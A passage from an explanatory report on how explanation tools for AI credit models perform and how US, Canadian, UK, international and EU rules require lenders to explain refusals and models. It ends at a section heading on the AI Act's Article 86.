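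With real data, nobody knows the true reasons for a prediction. The researchers therefore compared the tools with one another, with randomly chosen features, and with the features most closely correlated with the ones a tool had named. Such comparisons can show that one tool is better than another or no better than chance, but not that the best tool found the true principal reasons.

### Reasons for a refusal

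The first task used 3,000 applicants to whom XGBoost gave a default probability above 10 percent, the study's threshold for refusal. For each applicant and model, the tools had to identify the four features that drove the refusal. Five companies took part, and the researchers added four open-source versions. Four of the nine tools selected the features with the largest positive SHAP values, which raised the applicant's risk most. Two ranked features by the absolute size of the SHAP value, so they could select a feature that had lowered the applicant's risk. The other three used LIME.

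The nearest-neighbour test finds another applicant who is as similar as possible on the four named features and checks whether the model would refuse that person too, as it should if those features were enough for the refusal. This sufficiency test uses real applicants instead of altered inputs, so it avoids impossible combinations of values. But people who match on the named features also tend to match on whatever correlates with them, so a tool can pass by naming a stand-in for the feature the model used.

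The perturbation test moves the four features in the applicant's favour, within the range found in the data, and records the change in the predicted default probability. Everything else stays fixed, so this test asks whether the prediction depends on the named features themselves. The averages for both tests were:

| Model and tool | Neighbours the model accepts (low is better) | Change in default probability, in percentage points | Refused applicants who would now be approved |
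|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, positive SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex, LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex, random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic, positive SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic, LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic, random features | 27% | +1 | 2% |

For the complex models, LIME was hardly better than picking features at random, and its features moved the risk slightly in the wrong direction. The four tools that used positive SHAP values beat both the random and the correlated features every time, and their results were similar, with 3 to 6 percent of neighbours accepted. The two tools that ignored the sign of the SHAP value did much worse, with about a fifth of neighbours accepted. The single line of code that sorts the features therefore mattered more than the choice among vendors who sorted them correctly.

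For the logistic regression, by contrast, positive SHAP did better than LIME on the neighbours test and worse on the perturbation test. The two tests rank the same tools in opposite orders on the same model, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness did in the toy model, but this time with real applicants. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME improves here because its linear approximation suits a logistic model, but that doesn't settle which test a lender should rely on. For judging whether a notice is complete, the neighbours test is more relevant, since the applicant wants to know whether the stated reasons account for the refusal.

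Even with the best tool on the complex models, improving all four features it identified got only 15 percent of applicants approved. Many of the 3,000 applicants were far from approval, and in a model with hundreds of features, no four account for much of the prediction. The stated reasons may still be the principal ones, because Regulation B does not require that fixing them would lead to approval. But an applicant who fixes all four problems listed in a notice will usually still be denied.

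### When two tools name different reasons

The researchers measured agreement by counting how many of their four features two tools shared for the same applicant. Pairs of positive-SHAP tools shared 2.4 on average for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3, respectively. The 1.8 is surprisingly low, since the positive-SHAP tools all start from the same kind of SHAP value and did well on faithfulness. The differences come from implementation. One company, for example, considered only continuous features whose effect on risk always ran in the same direction. A refused applicant could therefore receive mostly different reasons depending on which of the faithful tools her bank had bought.

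Correlated features partly explain why the tools disagree. Where a traditional model has one feature for late mortgage payments, a complex one may have separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Someone who was 90 days late was also 30 days late, and the model spreads the effect over all three. If one tool lists the 30-day feature and another lists the 60-day feature, neither is wrong, because the model used both and both reflect the same trouble in the applicant's file. The measured correlations fit this account. On a scale from 0 to 100, the features that two positive-SHAP tools listed in the same position had an average correlation of 45 for the complex models, compared with 17 for random pairs of features. For LIME the average was 13, so its disagreements were not harmless in this way.

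Blattner and colleagues conclude that combining features into broader families removes most of the disagreement among the good tools, but their numbers only partly support this. When they sorted the features into 14 kinds of information, such as credit utilisation or severe delinquency, the overlap for the complex models rose from 1.8 to 2.25. That is close to the logistic regression's 2.4 before any grouping, but it removes only about a fifth of the disagreement. Sorting by loan product raised the overlap to 3.1, but there are only four product categories, and with so few even the LIME tools agreed on 2.4. The reasons on a notice are roughly as broad as the 14 kinds, so much of the disagreement would remain in the reasons given to applicants.

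This need not break the law, since Regulation B accepts more than one method of choosing reasons. Agreement between tools is not always good, because two tools can make the same mistake, and a good tool should disagree with one that picks features at random. Consistency is useful evidence only after each tool has passed a test of faithfulness.

The researchers are even more cautious about agreement across models. When they applied the same positive-SHAP tools to XGBoost and the larger neural network, only 30 percent of the features matched. The match was 25 percent for XGBoost and the logistic regression, and 7 percent or less for any pair that included the small neural network. This would worry someone who wants to learn what causes people to default, but a lender owes an applicant the reasons from the model it used to refuse her, and those may differ from another model's.

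### From reasons to a route to approval

The second task went beyond what the law requires. For each of the 3,000 applicants, the companies had to propose a small number of changes, ideally four at most, that would lead to approval within 12 months. The companies were told which features can change in a year and how much those features usually change.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes larger than any seen in a year |
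|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

Two tools got nearly all applicants approved, but neither would help a real applicant. One got 98 percent approved by XGBoost but proposed an average of 235 changes per person. The other got everyone approved by the logistic regression with just four changes each, but more than half of those changes were larger than anything the researchers had observed over a year.

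The proposed changes also overlapped little with the reasons for refusal. For the same applicant, a company's list of changes and its list of reasons typically shared two features under the logistic regression and one under the other models. The lists shared none for between a quarter and 37 percent of applicants. A notice that gave advice instead of reasons would therefore often omit a principal reason.

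A deeper problem with such advice is that the tools calculate how the model responds when a number in the file changes, whereas the applicant needs to know what happens when she changes her behaviour. If she pays down a credit card, several measures of utilisation fall together, and the tool may underestimate the benefit. If she uses a personal loan to pay it down, another balance goes up, and the tool may overestimate the benefit. Blattner and colleagues say that good advice would require knowing how the features affect one another, which nobody can learn from these data alone.

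### Explaining a gap between groups

Disparate impact is the legal doctrine behind the effects test that the CFPB removed from Regulation B in 2026. Under this doctrine, a neutral policy that harms a protected group more than others is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet. The CFPB's change did not settle whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits disparate impact, and courts have consistently found that it does, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026). The Supreme Court has also confirmed the doctrine under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Lenders therefore still have reasons to test for disparate impact.

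A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate of the minority group divided by that of the majority. Many lenders aim for at least 0.8. Blattner and colleagues compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white applicants, inferring each person's group from name and location. With approval thresholds set for an expected default rate of 5 percent among approved applicants, the ratio was 0.66 for the logistic regression, 0.73 for XGBoost and 0.81 for the larger neural network. The complex models were more accurate and approved the groups at more equal rates. Nobody had refined any of the models for fairness, as a lender would before using them, so the comparison may not hold for models in use.

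The tools then had to identify the ten features that contributed most to the gap. A feature can produce a gap only if the model relies on it and the two groups differ on it. Eight of the eleven tools in this part used both pieces of information. The other three did not measure how much the model relied on each feature. Two of these altered the data one feature at a time, and the third identified the features that best predict a person's group.

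To test the answers, the researchers resampled the applicants until a named feature had the same distribution in both groups, then recalculated the ratio. The six tools that combined SHAP with group differences beat randomly chosen features in 98 percent of cases, and equalising a feature they named raised the ratio by 0.17 on average. The two that used LIME or permutation importance instead of SHAP beat random features in 88 percent of cases, with the same average rise. The three tools that did not account for the model's reliance on a feature beat random features in only 19 percent of cases, with an average rise of 0.06. LIME was therefore good enough for this task, although it was nearly useless for explaining single refusals by complex models. Errors about individual applicants may partly cancel out across a whole group.

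Equalising one feature also changes others, because people with many bankruptcies usually have other defaults. When the researchers instead changed only the ten named features, the results were much weaker. In XGBoost, the gap between the groups' average predictions shrank from 0.57 to 0.51 standard deviations. But the adverse impact ratio at a 10 percent threshold worsened from 0.63 to 0.51, and only 4 percent of the answers improved it. In an unconstrained model, the same change can lower the predicted risk for some applicants and raise it for others. A vendor that claims to find "the drivers of disparity" should therefore say which disparity it means and how it changed the features.

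Agreement followed the same pattern as for refusals. The most faithful tools shared 7.7 of their ten features for the simple models and 5.7 for the complex ones, while the least faithful shared fewer than one.

### Using the explanation to build a fairer model

Lenders have traditionally used such a list to find a less discriminatory alternative by dropping or transforming the features at the top and retraining the model. Two companies recommended dropping features. For XGBoost, one approach reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate, and the other lost accuracy without reducing the disparity. Dropping features worked somewhat better for the logistic regression, partly because the researchers replaced the dropped features with new ones.

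Three automated searches did far better without needing explanations. The researchers' method penalised the gap between groups while the model was training. The second combined this penalty with adversarial debiasing, in which the model also learns to keep another model from guessing an applicant's group. The third used different features and settings, but not group membership, to produce many candidate models, and a separate team then chose among them. The third method matters to lenders who fear that using race to build a model could itself be unlawful discrimination.

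At a threshold of 20 percent, the original XGBoost models approved about 56 percent of minority applicants and 78 percent of the others. The fairest alternatives from the three searches raised the minority approval rate by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points. Among minority applicants who later defaulted, the approval rate also rose, by 7, 8 and 16 points. In general, raising the adverse impact ratio by about 0.10 lowered AUC by about 0.025. The gains persisted on a second set of applicants with a larger minority share and more defaults.

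Of the study's results, this one fits least well with the idea that explanations lead to better models. Several tools correctly described what lay behind the gap, but acting on those descriptions in the obvious way achieved little. A faithful list of features can still help a lender defend a feature as a business necessity or spot one that would embarrass it in public, but it is a poor guide to choosing a replacement model.

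### Model risk, and why no tool was best at everything

The third duty, model risk management, concerns the model as a whole. The tools had to identify the features that explain its overall behaviour and the changes in its predictions and accuracy when it is applied to applicants from a different period. As before, some tools identified features that explained a significant part of both, while others identified features that did no better than random or closely correlated ones.

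No tool or approach was best across the three duties, probably because each duty requires different information. For a notice, the sign of an attribution is essential, because a feature that helped the applicant can't be a reason for refusing her. For an overview of the model, a large effect in either direction matters. To explain a gap between groups, a tool needs information about group membership, which doesn't belong in the explanation of a single refusal. A lender that has validated a tool for its notices has therefore learned little about how well it would work in a discrimination review.

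### How lenders test for discrimination

Lenders' actual practices are less uniform than the study's design. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Everyone at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team and a required testing procedure. Many said their institution first rates each model by risk and looks more closely at models that affect consumers directly. After that, methods vary widely. The researchers invited more than 100 people and found participants partly through their own professional networks, so the least diligent lenders are probably missing.

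Much of the work is reviewing features one by one. Reviewers ask whether a feature is intuitively connected to creditworthiness and whether it correlates so closely with a protected characteristic that it could serve as a proxy. Both checks are reasonable protection against a model that uses a proxy for race, but neither shows how much the model relies on the feature. The FinRegLab tools that left this out were the ones that failed to explain the gap between groups, so a feature review can't replace testing the model's results.

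The interviews also suggest that lenders test for disparate impact because examiners check. Financial regulators can inspect a lender's practices routinely, without waiting for a complaint, and Black and colleagues identify this supervision as the main reason lenders comply. They carried out the interviews before the 2026 rule, so they describe what lenders did while federal regulators still expected these tests. If examiners stop checking, lenders may keep the procedures on paper but stop searching for fairer models, which lowers accuracy and therefore costs money.

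### Explanations that differ between groups

A lender can also treat groups unequally in the explanations themselves. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications on fairness and explanation and propose a definition. Let E(X) be the explanation for an applicant with features X, let X_rel be the features relevant to the task, and let a and b be two values of a protected attribute A. Explanations are fair if

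P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = b)

for every x and every set S of possible explanations. In words, applicants who are alike in everything relevant should get the same explanations with the same probability, whatever their group. Popoola and Sheppard illustrate a violation with two applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, so a test of outcomes finds nothing wrong. But one explanation counts debt more heavily against the applicant, and the other gives more credit for income.

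The definition is more useful for flagging a possible problem than as a target. If the model weighs debt differently for the two groups, faithful explanations must differ too, and a tool adjusted to make them match would hide the discrimination. If the model treats both groups alike but the explanations differ, the tool is at fault. Popoola and Sheppard list three sources of unequal explanations: a mismatch between explanation and model, the way the data represent each group, and differences in what people can act on. They also argue that no tool applied from outside to a finished model can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. Equal attributions would not be enough either, because one group may find the same explanation harder to understand or use.

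It is easier to check whether explanations are less accurate for some groups. The survey claims that explanation quality is systematically lower for demographic minorities, but it cites only one paper, from 2020, and the claim needs testing on credit data. Blattner and colleagues averaged their nearest-neighbour results over all 3,000 refused applicants, and a good average can conceal poor explanations for a smaller group. A lender could use the same test but calculate the share of accepted neighbours for each group, then compare it with the share for random features in the same group. The comparison is necessary because a group whose refused members are closer to the approval threshold will have more accepted neighbours under any tool.

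## What bank supervisors want to see about a model

A bank supervisor, the public authority that checks whether banks operate soundly, can demand a model's documentation and question the people who built it, whereas a refused applicant gets a few reasons and has no way to test them. Supervisors want to know whether the bank understands the model well enough to notice when it goes wrong, and rarely need to know why it refused one person.

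Bank supervisors use the term "model risk" for the risk that a bank loses money or breaks a rule because a model is wrong or misused. An explanation is one document in a file that also holds validation results (an independent check of the model), the approved uses, the known limits and a record of changes. The supervisor can check the explanation against the rest of the file. If the bank names income as the main factor, but the change record shows that developers dropped income two versions ago, the explanation is wrong or out of date.

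In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examined how well such files can work for AI models. They wrote the paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, but the views are their own. They reviewed research on explanation methods but tested no tools, and they compared model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

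### What supervisors mean by explainability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for how far someone can explain a model's output to a human, and "interpretability" for how far a human can understand its inner workings. A small decision tree is interpretable because anyone can follow its rules, but a large neural network is not, so the bank has to explain its output with a tool such as SHAP.

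Other institutions define explainability differently. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, defines it in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in nontechnical terms. That is closer to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call interpretability. American agencies defined explainability in 2021 as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. A bank that describes its model as explainable should therefore state which definition it uses.

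The definitions also emphasise the reader's understanding and assume that the explanation is faithful to the model. A simple but false explanation can convince a board that it understands the model when it does not.

### Weaknesses in the explanations

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of explanation methods. Explanations can be inaccurate, they can change drastically after a small change in the input, and they may not hold for a broader population. They can also be misleading but look plausible, and there is no universally accepted metric for their correctness or completeness.

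An explanation that doesn't hold for a broader population is a bigger problem for a supervisor than for an applicant, because the supervisor needs a description of the whole model. Suppose a high income lowers the risk score by 2 points for half of a bank's customers and raises it by 2 for the other half, because income interacts with another feature. The average attribution for income is zero, so a chart of averages would rank it last. A chart of average absolute values would rank it high but hide that the effect changes direction between customers. The supervisor therefore needs to see how the attributions vary across customers.

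Misleading explanations are a particular danger here because the bank chooses what goes into the file and wants the supervisor to accept the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), who show that people can manipulate black box models to produce misleading explanations. An honest bank faces a milder version of the problem because data scientists tend to favour tools that match their intuition.

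Banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against credit losses have to produce estimates that are "plausible and intuitive". But an AI model's unintuitive estimate can be the better one, according to Dutch supervisors cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. The requirement can therefore give a bank with such a model a reason to file the explanation that sounds most intuitive.

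### How general rules imply explanations

Only a couple of the guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed mention explainability, but the others set requirements that a bank can hardly meet without it. Boards must understand models well enough to challenge them. Documentation must cover a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits. Independent validators must judge whether the design is conceptually sound, which takes more than checking whether past predictions came true.

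Under the guidelines, banks should also rate each model's risk and apply stricter checks to riskier models. More complex models get higher risk ratings, so explanations matter most for the models that are hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, but the alternative would be to relax the checks on the models the bank understands least.

Models bought from outside companies are even harder to assess, because the seller may keep the code and training data secret. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models. Japan's guidelines allow validation to rely on the best available information where it has to. Under the United Arab Emirates' guidelines, a third-party model is not fit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Applied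 literally, this rule would probably exclude every large language model, since banks seldom know how the developers trained them.

### When a bank cannot fully explain a model

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would first make the bank justify the model's complexity. Its developers would have to show how much better the model performs than simpler alternatives in scenarios with substantially different inputs. The bank would set a standard of explainability for each use of the model, depending on the risk, and would probably need several explanation methods to meet it.

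If the model still falls short, they suggest that supervisors could grant a waiver. The model's performance would have to be "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models, and the gap in explainability would have to be limited. The bank would also need safeguards, such as:

- frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, some of them by third parties
- stricter data governance and human oversight
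- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly once a flaw appears.

Most of these safeguards check the outputs or limit the damage, and none shows what the model relies on. That is reasonable where errors show up quickly. A bank learns within weeks whether a transaction was fraudulent, and it can switch off a failing fraud model without knowing why it failed. But the mortgage defaults that prove a model wrong may come years after the loans. A model trained while house prices were rising can look excellent until they fall, whereas a faithful explanation could show early on that it depends heavily on recent price growth. Waivers therefore suit fraud detection better than long-term lending.

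It would also be hard to decide who qualifies, because Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give no way to measure whether an explainability gap is "limited". They note that no accepted metric exists.

One proposal is to set tighter limits on models that determine a bank's capital. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk and exposure, or they could apply a stricter output floor, which stops the model's result from falling too far below that of a standard calculation. If the standard calculation gives 100 million dollars and the floor is 80 percent, the bank must hold at least 80 million in capital, even if its own model gives 50 million. A floor works without an explanation of the model. It limits how much a bank can gain from an overoptimistic model, but doesn't show whether 80 million is enough.

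### Canada

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worked from the 2023 draft of Canada's guideline and from American guidance of 2011. Newer texts have replaced both.

Canada's final *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027. It comes from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises the country's federally regulated banks and insurers. Firms had asked for more guidance on explainability, so OSFI added it at several stages of a model's life. The owner proposing an AI model should consider how much explainability the use requires and whether a black-box model needs alternative controls. The institution's development standards should include explainability requirements, which can vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Independent reviewers then confirm that the outputs are "appropriately explainable", and at deployment the institution gives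 the explanations to the people who need them.

This is the most explicit of the three national texts, but OSFI does not define "appropriately". It also allows an institution to approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating controls or can justify the use. OSFI's list of what to monitor after deployment does not include explanations, so an institution could follow the guideline without checking for attribution drift. The model inventory must include limitations, approved uses and review dates, but it need not include the explanation method.

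### The United Kingdom

The PRA's principles, set out in its statement *SS1/23*, have applied since May 2024 to British banks that use their own models to calculate capital. In the original text, explainability is mainly a factor in rating a model's complexity. The PRA expects higher risk from models that are hard to explain in nontechnical terms, and banks may consider measures of explainability when they assign a rating. By August 2026, the PRA's online rulebook carried a notice that an updated version of the statement existed.

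The 2023 text comes closest to a real test in its documentation rule, under which an independent expert should be able to understand how the model operates, identify its main assumptions and limits, and replicate its results. A supervisor can check this by having someone try. But replication only shows that the records are complete. With the same data, code and settings, an expert could rebuild a neural network exactly without understanding why it rates one borrower as riskier than another.

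The PRA also expects boards to set thresholds for acceptable model performance and a tolerance for errors. It has no similar expectation for the accuracy of explanations.

### The United States

On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets.

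The new text mentions "interpretability measures" once and never uses the word "explainability". It describes these measures as a practical way to assess conceptual soundness when it is less useful to examine the model's theory. Comparison with other models is another option, so a bank could follow the guidance without filing any attributions.

The agencies also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance therefore creates no enforceable duty for an American lender to explain its model to its supervisor, although the lender does have an enforceable duty to give refused applicants accurate reasons.

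Generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) are outside the scope because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. Banks must rely on their own governance for both. According to KPMG, the agencies plan to ask the public for information on AI models, including these two kinds.

### The international practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, put 12 practices out for consultation in June 2026 in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The law firm Orrick's summary, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), lists "explainability and transparency" under the management of an AI system's life cycle, alongside data governance and human oversight. The FSB took comments until 22 July and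 scheduled the final report for October 2026.

The FSB describes the practices as a reference for boards and senior managers and does not intend them as an international standard. Its decisions are not binding, so even the final version will create a duty only where a national authority adopts it.

| Text | Property in words | Test or threshold for explanations | Evidence a bank could file |
|---|---|---|---|
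| OSFI, final guideline | Explainability appropriate to the intended use | None; the institution sets its own requirements | The requirements, and the reviewer's findings against them |
| PRA, 2023 text | Workings that people can understand in nontechnical terms | None; replication tests only the documentation | An independent rebuild, plus tests of how outputs respond to inputs |
| Federal Reserve, 2026 guidance | Interpretability, as one route to conceptual soundness | None | Attributions or a comparison with a simpler model, with the validator's critique |
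| FSB, June 2026 consultation | Explainability and transparency | Not intended as a standard | A board record of which models need explanations and who checks them |

### Can anyone tell whether a bank has complied?

Supervisors have good reasons to keep the wording flexible. A simple regression needs no attribution tool, and a model that sorts customer emails needs less explanation than one that sets capital. Methods also change faster than rules. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017, so the 2011 American guidance could not have named either. Requiring a single metric would also be a poor choice, because measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and banks would choose tools that score well on the required one.

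At roundtables the PRA held in February, banks and insurers agreed that its principles left them enough room to innovate (PRA, 2026). Their approval is weak evidence that the principles work, since the same firms would bear the cost of stricter ones.

The objection is that neither a bank nor its supervisor can establish whether the bank has done enough. Two banks could file contradictory explanations of similar models and both call them appropriate. Without a test, examiners will tend to judge explanations only by how plausible they sound.

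Naming a tool instead of a measure does not solve this. In guidance summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the international association of insurance supervisors suggests that insurers could deploy complex AI provided they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME, though it adds that such tools have limitations. But in the FinRegLab study, LIME was hardly better than random at finding the reasons for complex models' refusals, so a firm could meet that condition with nearly worthless explanations.

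The objection is right about the current texts, but supervisors could fix the problem without setting a universal threshold. They already let banks choose performance measures and thresholds, as long as the banks do so in advance and independent validators check the results. They could do the same for explanations.

Suppose a bank claims that five factors drive its mortgage model. Before testing, it commits that at least 85 percent of borrowers should stay in the same risk grade when validators keep those five factors at each borrower's values and set all others to typical values. In the test, 91 percent stay in the same grade, compared with 38 percent when the validators keep five randomly chosen factors instead. The validators then recompute the attributions on 20 different samples of borrowers, and the same five factors rank highest in 18 of them.

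These figures are invented, but a file like this would contain a claim that the tests could have disproved. The first test measures faithfulness, in the sense of sufficiency, and the second measures stability. The random comparison matters because some tools in the FinRegLab study did no better than chance at describing a model's overall behaviour. A supervisor could still object that 85 percent is too low, or that no real borrower has typical values for everything else.

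A bank might respond by choosing an easy test. Supervisors would need staff who can recognise one, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training them is difficult. But supervisors see files from many banks, so they could request the same test for similar models and learn what a good result looks like.

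## The European right to an explanation of an automated decision

A supervisor can demand a bank's whole file on a model, and in the European Union a person turned down by the model can demand an explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on 27 February 2025, is the leading authority on what that person must be given. The court, which interprets EU law for national courts, was ruling in a dispute over a phone contract for 10 euros a month.

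### CK and the phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. By then it had told CK little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

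The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined. The city thought the company had explained enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert listed the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

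The Vienna court had good reason to want the explanation checked. The information CK had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The explanation was easy to follow, but it apparently described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

### What the company has to explain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still have a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation,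 because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that it does.

The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled on credit scores in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) summarises the ruling as applying Article 22 to an agency's score if the client draws strongly on it. An agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 by arguing that it only calculates scores and its clients make the decisions. This is why Dun & Bradstreet could owe CK an explanation even though it was the phone operator that refused her.

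The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the process that was used. The CJEU derived this requirement from the right's main purpose, which is to let people state their view and contest the decision. They cannot properly do either without first understanding the reasons for it.

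The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't meet its duty by handing over its algorithm, a complex formula or a description of every step, even if these are perfectly faithful to how the decision was made. It also can't refuse to explain a decision because its model, such as a neural network, is too complicated.

The English text of the judgment requires a description that lets the person understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but its version fits the rest of the judgment better, since a list of data alone would hardly describe a procedure.

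Some national courts had previously required less. Górski cites Dutch and Austrian rulings that a company only has to disclose the aggregate weights of its factors, meaning their weights across all cases. He shows that these can mislead. For example, a model may give income half the weight overall, even though one applicant was refused because of her credit history. If she saw only the aggregate weights, she would spend her objection arguing about her income. Because the CJEU requires an explanation of the result in the person's own case, aggregate weights alone should no longer be enough.

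The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between CK's actual profile and the result it had reported to her. It did not adopt the expert's list or rule that she must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. Another part of Article 15 lets her check whether her personal data are correct, but she can rarely establish without help whether the company has truthfully described what it did with the data.

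### Who weighs the trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU rejected this rule because the GDPR requires the interests to be weighed in each case, and a national law cannot decide the result in advance.

If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the material to the competent data protection authority or court. That body, rather than the company, weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The expert's list of other people's scores is the kind of material the company would have to submit.

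This procedure also lets an authority check some of what the person cannot, because it can compare the real calculation with the explanation even if the customer sees only the explanation. The Vienna court had asked about this use. In its answer, the CJEU mentioned only balancing interests, but an authority that holds both would have little reason not to compare them. The procedure can be slow, though. CK won her first ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

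### Showing how different data would have changed the result

The CJEU suggested that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. Because the CJEU permitted this form without requiring it, a company may explain its decision in another way, and a national court may still find a counterfactual inadequate.

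Suppose a company approves customers who score at least 60, and an applicant scores 54. These figures are invented:

| Item in her file | Value used | Alternative value | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24 | 40 | 62 | Approved |
| Time at current address | 1 year | 5 years | 61 | Approved |
| Unpaid bills | 1 | 0 | 57 | Refused |

A company that reported only the second row would be telling the truth, but the applicant may have better arguments about the other two. She may object to being judged by her age. Or the unpaid bill may belong to somebody else, in which case the full table would show her that correcting it won't be enough. The CJEU's phrase covers the personal data "taken into account". The whole table meets that description more easily than one row chosen by the company, though the judgment doesn't spell this out.

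Counterfactuals for contesting a decision differ from counterfactuals that serve as advice. In Górski's example, a counterfactual tool shows an applicant that she would have received the loan if she were 50 or younger. A tool designed to give advice would omit this, because nobody can become younger, and suggest cancelling her credit cards instead. But the counterfactual about her age gives her better grounds for a complaint. A tool limited to features people can change will hide the features they have most reason to challenge.

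### The credit directive and the AI Act

EU consumer credit law now contains its own right to an explanation. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 18* (2023) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. This threshold is much lower than the GDPR's "solely", so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve the model's output. The consumer may request a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She may also state her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her after an automated assessment must tell her that it was automated and how to contest it. Unlike the American notice of principal reasons, the explanation comes only on request.

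The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* (2023) required member states to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) reports that Ireland's regulations apply from that day, and dawn.fi's *"Osta nyt, maksa myöhemmin" -maksutavoille uudet säännöt* (2026) reports the same of Finland's. The new rules cover credit of up to 100,000 euros, including many small "buy now, pay later" purchases. They don't cover mortgages, and most existing contracts stay under the old rules, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026). CK would probably still have needed the GDPR, since an ordinary monthly phone contract is not usually a credit agreement.

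The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as credit scoring. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Rule | Who explains, and to whom | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The company responsible for the data, to the person | The procedure and principles actually applied |
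| Credit directive, Article 18 | The lender, to the consumer on request | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider, in its technical documentation | Design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The provider, to the deployer | Capabilities, limits, how to interpret outputs, and human oversight |
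| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a later chapter than these duties, the one on monitoring and market surveillance, so its start date is open to argument. The article is unlikely to have much effect, though, before the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

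### Does Article 86 reach credit scoring?

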